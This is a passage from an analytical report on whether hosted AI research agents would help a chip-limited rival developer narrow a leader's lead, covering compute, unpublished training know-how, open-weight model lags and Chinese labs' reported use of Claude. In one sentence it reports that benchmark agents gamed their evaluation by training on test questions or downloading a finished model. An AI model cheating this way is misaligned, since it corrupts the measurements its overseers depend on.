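The recipient also needs compute for the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can run many automated researchers in parallel only as long as it has the compute for them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on such agents, so the share could still be small.

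In Tadepalli's model, a fixed number of chips can hold back a developer's progress. As models improve, they can do more kinds of research task, but the same chips have to cover more tasks. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if models take on more kinds of task and the compute needed for each task also falls quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases when inputs were drawn at random from the range of published estimates, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain.

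Hosted access removes this limit for the recipient, since the provider's chips run the agents. If the recipient instead built equally good agents from an open-weight model and needed 5,000 of its 50,000 chips to run them, it would have a tenth less compute for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, its gain from tripled labour would be 1.17, compared with 1.29 with hosted access. At an elasticity of 2, it would be 1.98, compared with 2.04. Hosted access therefore helps by supplying compute even when the provider's model is no better than what the recipient already has, and it helps more when labour is a poor substitute for chips.

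This advantage may not last. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its reports, includes an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that takes 5,000 chips today would take a few hundred next year. OpenAI's figures suggest that developers have so far used such savings to run more and better agents, so the recipient might still want every chip it could free up.

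A provider that restricts a recipient's chips but sells it uncapped use of an agent therefore gives back some of the compute it has withheld. This also slows the provider's own research if the chips serving the agent would otherwise have run its experiments. If the leader moved 5,000 of its 200,000 chips from its own experiments to the recipient's agents, its research output would fall by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, while the recipient's would be about 10 per cent higher than if the recipient had to run the agents itself. The leader could use the recipient's payments to buy more chips, as long as chips were for sale.

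## Whether models can pass on unpublished training know-how

A recipient that is short of chips can save a lot of computing time if it knows which experiments to skip. Suppose the leader tried 100 ideas for improving its training and ten of them worked. The hypothetical recipient would need all 50,000 of its chips for about 58 days to test the same 100 ideas, each at 1 per cent of the cap. If it knew which ten had worked, it could check them in under six days. A model that passed on what the leader had learned would therefore save the recipient about seven weeks, which faster coding would not.

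Know-how here means whatever a team needs beyond the published paper to reproduce its result. It includes the settings that work, the signs that a run is about to fail, and which ideas have already failed. Papers rarely cover the failed ideas. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026), a study of agents that post-train a small model, observes that published reports usually describe the final recipe and not the search that produced it.

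### Lasers and bombs

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied this problem in the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968 and announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anybody who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins met nobody who had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

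Often the missing detail was one nobody had thought to write down. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor that needed a short connection to the laser's top electrode. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. People who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, so the connection was too long and the laser did not work.

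The builders did not fully understand their own lasers either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. But a third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

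Collins calls this kind of knowledge tacit because it lies in what people can do, and they may be unable to put it into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb design also depends on it. They argue that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, a state that later wanted the weapons would have to partly reinvent them.

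AI training is easier to copy than a laser, because most of the apparatus is software and every run produces a log. Much of the know-how is therefore secret rather than tacit, recorded in code, settings files and experiment records that the leader has chosen not to publish. The tacit part is the judgement of people who have watched many runs, and it moves with them when they change jobs. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, reports that researchers there commonly move between companies.

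A hosted model could supply know-how by repeating something from its training data, combining published work from many sources, diagnosing problems from the recipient's code and logs, or rediscovering a method through experiments.

### Repeating the training data

A model cannot have learned the finished recipe for its own training from its pretraining data, because the developer collects that data before the recipe is complete. But the data could include internal documents about earlier models, and the recipe for last year's model would be enough to speed up the research of a recipient twelve months behind.

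The provider has more control over this route than over the other three, since it chooses the training data. It can leave out its own code, logs and internal discussions, or use them only for a version it keeps in-house, but the model it sells may then be worse at engineering. The provider can also test the model before release by asking it about experiments that only its own staff know of.

Outsiders cannot run that test because they cannot tell a true account of the provider's methods from a plausible invention. This is also why there is little public evidence on what models know about their own training. If the model's answer was that a certain setting had worked at large scale, a recipient would also be unable to confirm it without running the experiment, but would at least know which experiment to run first.

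Leaving documents out of a model's training data does not remove skills the model learns in other ways. Suppose the provider trains its model on thousands of exercises in repairing broken training code, some based on the provider's past failures. The model may then recognise a failing run without having read a rule for it. This skill resembles the laser builders' tacit knowledge, since neither the provider nor the recipient can write it down. If the provider withdrew the model, the recipient would lose the skill, except for whatever its engineers had learned by watching the model. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues suggests that this might not be much.

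### Combining published work

Developers of open-weight models publish a good deal about how they train them. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders note that open-weight models have revealed much about reinforcement learning, although their developers still keep some things secret, such as the mix of training data. Buck and Anders are asking what outsiders need to know to make AI safer, and for that purpose they doubt that the missing data mixes are very important. A team that wants to build a strong model does need the data mix.

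A model helps with this material because it has already read much of it. It can connect a setting in one report with a warning in another and a fix in public code, work that might take an engineer weeks. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent's background knowledge as a prior that concentrates its proposals on the small set of recipes likely to work. In their experiment, four agents independently chose the same public collection of worked reasoning examples within the first hour, and the alternatives they tried later scored lower.

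The four agents were fast, but they were copies of one model, so they started with the same ideas and tested few others. If a recipient's 500 researchers all relied on the provider's model, they might likewise settle quickly on the standard recipe, which the leader has probably already improved on.

The provider can do little to limit this route. It could make the model refuse questions about training language models, but the reports would remain public, and an open-weight model given them could provide much of the same help.

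### Diagnosing code and logs

The closest equivalent to a visit from an experienced laser builder is a model that reads the recipient's own code and logs. Collins describes a member of the Canadian laboratory who realised, only because of his previous experience, that another group's laser worked because of a property of its transformer then thought insignificant. Similarly, someone who has seen the same pattern in an earlier training run can recognise which of many numbers matters.

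The savings could be large. If the model helped the team notice a fault a week sooner in a 60-day run at the cap, and the team had to repeat everything after the fault, the team would save 350,000 chip-days, or about 12 per cent of the run.

Chan and colleagues pointed out that it is not known how well models do this on large runs. On small runs the results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that their agents caught problems with the format, length and difficulty of their training data, and noticed when an automatic checker could not score an answer, but rarely checked whether the answers in the data were correct. A team that relied on such an agent might end up with a well-organised dataset containing many wrong answers.

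Faults that appear only in very large runs are probably the hardest for a hosted model to diagnose, because few public logs of such runs exist. The provider has such logs, and keeping them out of the training data would limit this route as well as the first. The provider could also refuse to analyse logs from runs above a certain size, although a recipient could send short extracts without the numbers that reveal the run's size.

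To get a diagnosis from a hosted model, the recipient must send its code and logs to the provider's servers, so know-how would also flow to the provider. A state trying to catch up may not want its rival to read its training code, and may use the hosted model only for less sensitive work.

### Rediscovering by experiment

An agent that can run experiments can work out a training recipe without being told it, by proposing changes, training a model with each one and keeping those that improve the score. Researchers have tested this mostly on models small enough to train in minutes or hours.

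In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents edited a program that trains a small language model from scratch, and each experiment took five minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. The agents tried to lower the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. A group of agents, divided into teams for the model's design, its training schedule and the method of adjusting its weights, reached 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65 to reach the same score. In another comparison, the single agent tried 100 changes and kept none. The easy gains seem to run out quickly, as they did when METR's agents worked on NanoGPT.

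Post-training, which the cap would still allow, is a better test for the hypothetical recipient. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to post-train base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The best agent in March 2026 scored less than half as high as the developers' own post-trained versions, which show what the unpublished recipes can achieve. Agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model, and neither counts as rediscovery.

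Newer agents have come closer. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, reached about four fifths of the official model's score on one of the four base models. It beat the official model at calling software functions (93.5 to 84), which a program can easily check, but scored far lower on open-ended writing (13.6 to 49.2), which is harder for a program to check.

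Zhou and colleagues, at ByteDance and three American universities, gave their agents more time and more chips. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, post-trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran for 104 hours without research advice from people, at a total cost of about $12,000. The goal was a single model that did well on six kinds of task. To guard against training to the test, Zhou and colleagues also scored the final model on a second set of questions that the agents had not been told about.

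| Test | Agents and resources | Agents' score | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PostTrainBench*, average of four models | Best agent, 10 hours on 1 chip | 23.2 | 51.1 |
| *TrainExplorer*, Qwen3-4B only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 44.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, known questions | 4 agents, 104 hours on 32 chips | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, hidden questions | As above | 48.2 | 47.9 |

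The tests use different questions, so scores can be compared only within a row. The agents' narrow lead in the last two rows is best read as a tie. Under the settings the agents worked with, their model scored 66.1 and the official model 66.4.

The agents used a different method from the one Alibaba has described for its small Qwen3 models, which it trained on the outputs of its larger ones. The agents were not allowed to use a larger model. They used public data, much of which stronger models had helped to write, and combined reinforcement learning, averaging the weights of several versions, and training on the outputs of their own earlier versions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to recombining known methods with some small changes. The difference in method hardly matters for the gap, because a recipient that reaches the leader's score in another way has still caught up.

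Two features of the experiment made the task easier than it would be for a real recipient. The official model dates from July 2025, so the agents could draw on more than a year of later research and data. They also started with working code for each main method, a system that ran and restarted their jobs, and reliable scoring. Zhou and colleagues had improved these tools by looking for where agents got stuck in earlier attempts, so the tools contained some know-how that people had supplied. A recipient with 500 researchers could build similar tools, but that would take time.

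The more serious doubt is whether these results hold for larger models, since they all come from models with at most 4 billion parameters. Epoch AI cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an innovation that saves more compute as training runs get larger, so an agent limited to small runs could miss the next such innovation. Epoch AI also suggests that developers with few chips may try riskier ways of saving compute, since they lose less when a run fails than developers whose runs are many times larger.

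The provider could limit this route by capping each customer's use of the agent, but the cap would have to be very low. Zhou and colleagues' entire experiment used as much chip time as the recipient's cluster supplies in about four minutes, and many ordinary companies spend more than $12,000 on coding agents. Restricting the recipient's chips would limit this route more.

### How many months the secrets are worth

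A hosted model can reveal little unpublished know-how if most of the training methods are already public, but if the unpublished part is worth months of progress, even a partial leak could threaten the provider's lead.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the effect of unpublished know-how indirectly. They compared the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of the difference in scores came from training compute, progress shared by all developers, and the company that built each model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Across all the models, the company accounted for 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in scores.

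This seems to favour the view that secrets matter little, but the recipient in the offer cannot rely on larger training runs to make progress, because its agreement caps them. It is more like the study's developers of smaller models, some of whom used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Know-how matters most to developers whose runs are limited in this way.

The study's figures can also be roughly converted into time. Shared progress multiplied the effect of a given amount of compute by 7.5 over about 20 months. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, which equals about eight months of shared progress at that pace. For Microsoft the factor is about 60, or more than three years. A lead that large is hard to believe as a measure of know-how, and may partly reflect training aimed at the kind of question in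 MMLU-Pro. Both comparisons are with small developers, so the advantage over a recipient with 500 researchers would be smaller. The data also end in March 2025, before most of the recent progress in post-training.

Buck and Anders put the value of inside information lower. They guess that working at a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing everything outsiders will know 2.5 months from now, and company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer. The estimate covers information that helps make AI go well, so it is only a loose guide to what a rival would gain. They think that few important technical secrets remain, and that many spread through gossip. Buck says researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks of important company information.

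Some past secrets lasted longer. OpenAI had an early version of its method for training models to reason step by step by November 2023, and released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that open-weight developers needed another 8.5 months to match o1 on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's head start over them was therefore about 18 months, and for more than half of that time nobody outside the company could study the result. Open-weight developers matched the first strong coding agents sooner, 4.8 to 6 months after release. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which rivals identify the main advance in a new model, work out how it was done and reproduce it.

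Benchmark scores overstate how much developers behind the frontier have learned about frontier training methods. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that distillation replicates a model's behaviour but not the methods that produced it. Buck and Anders similarly argue that open-weight developers' algorithms are probably further behind than their models' scores suggest.

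The remaining know-how may also be hard to pass on because it consists of many small details. Interconnects describes building a strong model as meticulous work on data, design and training code, in which each part adds a little and teams have to drop good ideas that do not fit with the rest. A hosted model could not convey all of that in an answer, but an agent could help a team work through it faster. This suggests that the routes that matter are rediscovery and diagnosis, neither of which a provider can close by keeping its own documents out of the training data.

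If the leader's secrets were worth 2.5 months to the recipient, and the provider's model helped the recipient recover half of them, the gap would shrink by about five weeks, on top of any gain from doing ordinary work faster. If the secrets were worth eight months, the gap would shrink by four months. Either reduction would happen only once, unless the leader kept finding new secrets and the recipient kept recovering them at the same rate.

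## What closed models add over open-weight ones

An open-weight model can give a recipient much of the help that a provider's agent gives, including writing code, reading logs and searching for training recipes. The recipient can download one without signing anything. Premise 4 is that the recipient could not get the same help from models it already has.

Marginal uplift is the recipient's speed with access divided by its speed with the best tool it would otherwise use. Suppose the recipient's researchers work 1.4 times as fast with the provider's agent as they would without AI, and 1.3 times as fast with the best agent they could build around an open-weight model. Access then multiplies their speed by 1.4 / 1.3, or about 1.08.

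A recipient that is refused access will use the open agent, so a provider that compares access with no AI will think the offer is far more dangerous than it is. Suppose the leader also works at 1.4 times its speed without AI throughout the two-year agreement. The twelve-month gap would shrink to about 8.6 months if the recipient had access and to 10.3 months if it used the open agent, but would grow to 15.4 months if it used no AI. Access therefore shortens the lead by 1.7 months compared with the open agent, while the comparison with no AI gives nearly seven.

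The hosted agent adds even less if the recipient keeps its most sensitive code away from the provider. If the recipient used the hosted agent for half its work and the open one for the rest, the speedup factor over the open agent alone would fall from 1.08 to about 1.04.

Some governments and companies have already had to find a next-best tool. Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the US Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can only have affected the release's timing and marketing. Still, customers who lost access could download a substitute the next day.

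### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models about three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of repeated calculations on resampled data. Requiring a strictly higher score gives a lag of six months.

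The longer figure fits better with the gap in scores. The best open model was on average 8 points behind, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low, because leading companies do not always release their best models and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see or train on.

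*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured the second effect as the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

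The private figure could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. Some closed developers may also have seen part of the private material. Even so, the difference between public and private results is large enough to suggest that open developers train more closely to the public tests. A recipient's own code is more like a private benchmark, since no model has trained on it.

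Even a short lag can leave an open model well behind the best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models using Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark scores. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching the closed GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the closed Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 9-point difference is the relevant one because the recipient would be choosing between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5.

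The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in tests of hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 AISI had found open models 6 to 10 months behind, so the lag narrowed. But the tests covered only cyber capabilities, and AISI warned that future open models might not repeat the recent jumps in ability made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

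CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test that involves turning software flaws into working attacks.

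The most optimistic estimates for open models come from Mozilla, a long-standing supporter of open-source software. Its first report on open-source AI put the performance gap with the best closed models at 3 per cent. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gave Mozilla's newer estimate as four months. The gap is larger on hard agent tasks than these averages suggest. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, notes that GPT-5.5 solved 83.4 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a computer's command line, while the best open model solved 67.9 per cent.

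Later evidence suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its results, put open models about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test in September 2026. In October it put GLM-5.3, then the best open model for cyber tasks, six to seven months behind on an index of cyber benchmarks.

In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecast a possible nine-month gap, citing the delayed Chinese releases, the new US rule on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation. It also compared scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which were 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse, so this 18-point difference is not comparable with the 9-point difference in June.

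ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, are six to seven months behind American ones. It suggests adding about two months for models that American companies use internally before releasing them. The recipient would not get unreleased models either, so under the bargain those two months would remain part of the provider's head start.

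We can convert the lag into marginal uplift using the speeds assumed earlier, where the leader's newest internal model makes researchers 1.44 times as fast and each month of progress adds 0.02. If the provider releases each model after three months, hosted access makes the recipient's researchers 1.38 times as fast. An open model four months behind the released one makes them 1.30 times as fast.

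| Open model's lag behind released closed models | Speed with open model | Marginal uplift from access | Extra research over two years, in months at the pre-AI pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.9 |
| 7 months | 1.24 | 1.11 | 3.4 |
| 9 months | 1.20 | 1.15 | 4.3 |

If the lag is seven months, access would give the recipient about 3.4 extra months of research over the agreement. The leader would do that much research in a little over two months at its current speed. If the provider delayed access by the same seven months, the recipient would gain nothing over the open-weight models it could download.

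### Long tasks

The table is based on the assumption that an open model speeds up research as much as the older closed model it matches on benchmarks. That may be wrong for long tasks, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row.

If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes the task 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50). An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes it only 8 per cent of the time.

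| Steps in the task | 98% success per step | 95% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% |

The two agents would look similar on short tasks. Real agents recover from some mistakes by reading error messages and trying again. If each agent caught and repaired half its mistakes, they would finish 61 and 28 per cent of the 50-step tasks, so the better agent would still be more than twice as likely to finish.

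The same calculation can be applied to the Terminal-Bench scores. If a job consisted of five tasks as hard as those in the benchmark, and any one failure ruined it, GPT-5.5 would finish about 40 per cent of such jobs and the best open model about 14 per cent.

AISI's results are more direct evidence. One of its simulated networks requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about the same on the short tasks, but on this network GLM-5.2 kept pace only until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Only the second weakness would carry over to AI research.

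METR's time horizons measure the length of software and research tasks that models can complete, but there are few results for open models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* notes that METR's last result for a Chinese model was from November 2025, when a version of Kimi K2 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. Epoch AI's general index showed open models only about three months behind in that period. This is a single old result, but it suggests that open models lagged much further behind on long tasks than on the general index.

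ChinaTalk gives a reason to expect the opposite for coding. It thinks China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, because Chinese developers can check code by running tests, which makes it cheap to train on, and can see the actions of American coding agents even when the provider hides the model's reasoning. Cloutier and colleagues similarly consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Interconnects replies that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Both views can be right if open models now do last winter's coding work well but the most useful work has moved on to longer tasks.

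How much a difference in reliability matters also depends on how researchers supervise their agents. Suppose a 50-step coding task takes a researcher ten hours by hand, and each check of an agent's work takes half an hour. She can check after every ten steps and have the agent redo any failed stretch, or check only at the end and have it redo the whole task if anything is wrong. As before, coding fills 40 per cent of her week.

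| How she checks | Agent with 98% per step | Agent with 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten steps | 3.1 hours per task, 1.38 times as fast overall | 4.2 hours per task, 1.30 times as fast overall |
| Once at the end | 1.4 hours per task, 1.53 times as fast overall | 6.5 hours per task, 1.16 times as fast overall |

When researchers check the work often, the better agent's marginal uplift is only 1.06, even though it is more than four times as likely to finish the whole task unaided. If a single check at the end is enough, researchers with the better agent would hand over the whole task and work 1.53 times as fast. Those with the weaker agent would do better to keep checking every ten steps and work 1.30 times as fast, so the marginal uplift would be 1.17. Benchmark lags therefore understate the closed model's contribution mainly when researchers can hand over long tasks and judge the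 results quickly.

Low prices can make up for unreliability when a program can check the results. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A team could therefore make about 44 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an 8 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 97 per cent of the time, and an automatic test could pick it out. Attempts at a hard task may fail for the same reason, which would lower that figure. But a lot of AI engineering can be tested automatically, for example by checking that training code still gives correct results when it runs faster. The closed model probably keeps its largest advantage on long jobs that a person can judge quickly and a program can't.

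Some developers prefer to supervise closely anyway. Another commenter on the benchmark analysis has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and the small open model Qwen3.6 27B, and sometimes chooses the small one because using it forces them to keep understanding the code. The better model's reliability would matter less to a team that worked this way.

### If open models stop or fall further behind

Closed models would add more over open-weight ones if developers stopped releasing the weights of strong models. *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (The News International, July 2026, citing Reuters) reported that China's commerce ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. By November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in the world, so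 the talks had not ended such releases. Developers may also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba sells the larger version of Qwen 4 only as a hosted service, according to Tom's Hardware.

Models that people have already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall further behind each month. On the assumptions in the earlier table, an open model that gives a speed of 1.30 today would still give 1.30 in a year, while hosted access would give 1.62. The marginal uplift of hosted access over the open model would rise from 1.06 to 1.25.

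This would matter most to a recipient that can't build a strong model itself, such as the state with twenty machine-learning engineers. A Chinese recipient would lose little, because limits on foreign access would not stop Chinese developers from using Chinese models. The recipient in the original offer could build a coding agent around its own best model, which is twelve months behind. On the same assumptions, that agent would give it a speedup of 1.20, so access could multiply its speed by at most about 1.15 more at the start, however far the open models fell behind.

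Open developers could also keep publishing but fall further behind, since the best of them are Chinese and depend on scarce chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that this advantage should by itself put American developers about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk itself estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American ones at all. If the best open model were 13 months behind, a recipient with nothing better of its own would work at a speed of 1.12, and access would multiply that by a further 1.23.

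IFP's estimate rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, and ChinaTalk suspects that the benefit of following is larger. If either is roughly right, a provider that blocks distillation also makes its hosted model more valuable as a research tool, because the open alternatives will be weaker.

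## Chinese developers who built models with Claude despite the ban

The closest thing to a real test of whether access helps a trailing developer catch up comes from China, where AI researchers used Claude Code to build models that compete with Anthropic's, although Anthropic had forbidden it. Unlike the hypothetical recipient, they had signed no agreement that obliged them to hold back. Their labs otherwise resembled the recipient, with capable researchers, too few chips, and models some months behind the leader's.

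### The ban and the continued use

Anthropic's terms barred use of its services in China before September 2025, but the company acknowledged that Chinese firms kept using them. That month it also barred firms that were majority Chinese-owned, directly or indirectly, so that they could not avoid the ban by using subsidiaries. Anthropic cited the risk to its lead in AI and argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reported that the rule took effect immediately and that Anthropic expected to lose some business to rivals.

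Ten months later, on 2 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial, a payments company, and engineers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were still getting round the restrictions to use Claude. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, a summary of the report, the information about ByteDance came from five of its employees. This use broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly no American or Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Both companies train their own language models, but neither summary gives the share of users who worked on those models rather than on products such as shopping apps, where using Claude would not advance AI research.

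The next day it emerged that Alibaba would bar its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July. According to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026), employees had to uninstall Anthropic's models and agents and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's in-house tool. The company was reacting to hidden code in Claude Code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese AI developer. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that an Anthropic employee described this code as an experiment from March to counter account abuse and distillation, and said that stronger safeguards had since replaced it. The ban suggests that more than a few Alibaba staff had been using the tool.

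### What visitors heard in the laboratories

Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026. In Beijing, his group visited Z.ai, Moonshot, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.ai. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that all the researchers mentioned building with Claude, and some also mentioned coding tools built around their own companies' models, such as Kimi and GLM. Few mentioned OpenAI's Codex, which was then becoming more popular in California. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, an interview with Shao, he called Chinese researchers "very Claude-pilled".

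Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, gives much the same account. It describes technicians who used Claude Code to build their models, one of whom wrote instructions in English rather than Chinese. Because the writer attended some of the same meetings as Lambert, it adds confidence that Lambert heard correctly but little evidence about other companies or staff.

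Lambert told Shao that two to four communications staff usually sat in on the visits, and more at the largest companies. Lingua Sinica warns that the hosts wanted to make a good impression and that the group met only a few people at each company. But the hosts' wish to impress probably makes the testimony about Claude more credible, because a company doesn't look good when its researchers prefer a foreign rival's product to its own.

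The accounts give much weaker evidence about how much the researchers used Claude and what for. "Building with Claude" could mean using it to write a few scripts a week or running an agent that launches experiments all night. Anthropic publishes the share of its own code that Claude writes, but no Chinese developer has published such a figure. The visitors also did not report that anyone had measured a speedup, and METR's first experiment showed that programmers can feel faster while working more slowly.

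### A researcher who left ByteDance

Che interviewed Zhang Chi in the April 2026 podcast episode *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. Zhang had spent about a year in Seed, ByteDance's main AI department. He had recently become an assistant professor at Peking University, so he could speak more freely than the researchers Lambert met. At ByteDance he worked on a small team that trained models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. He knew less about the pretraining and post-training teams, which are mostly responsible for the company's flagship models.

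Zhang's most concrete example of an agent doing AI research comes from one of his students, who had OpenClaw, an AI agent popular in China, monitor training runs. The agent checked a run every half hour or hour. If a chip failed or the training stalled, it stopped the run, looked for the bug and restarted it while the student slept. Zhang called this "a magic moment". The story shows that agents could take over the overnight repairs that fill much of a researcher's week, even in a university group. It is not evidence that ByteDance used Claude to supervise training, because the run belonged to a student and Zhang did not mention which model powered OpenClaw.

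Che asked Zhang whether everybody in Chinese AI now used Claude Code. Zhang said no, giving himself as an example because he felt more comfortable with GitHub Copilot, but he agreed that everybody used American agents of some kind. He also thought that future ByteDance models would be partly built with Claude Code. That claim carries less weight than what he saw himself, because Che's question had suggested it and Zhang was predicting what his former employer would do.

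Zhang found Claude Code and Codex so useful in his own work that part of him no longer wanted to train doctoral students, because he could give the agents the same instructions for less money. He found Chinese models not "really practical" for the same jobs. A former colleague had adapted Claude Code's leaked software and could have connected it to a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek, but Zhang thought the result would be far less useful because most of the value lay in the model. If he is right, hosted access to an American model was considerably more useful for work like his in early 2026 than what a Chinese researcher could get at home. Stronger Chinese models have come out since, including GLM-5.2 in June.

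Zhang also believed that the gap between Chinese and American models was growing. He thought his colleagues and students would agree, but that the heads of listed companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax would not. Those executives have investors to reassure, but Zhang had just left the industry because he found the work dull, which may have affected his view. He attributed the gap mainly to poor training data, weaker internal software and a shortage of chips that slowed iteration. He had heard that Google could complete a full round of pretraining and post-training in three months, and thought ByteDance probably needed six.

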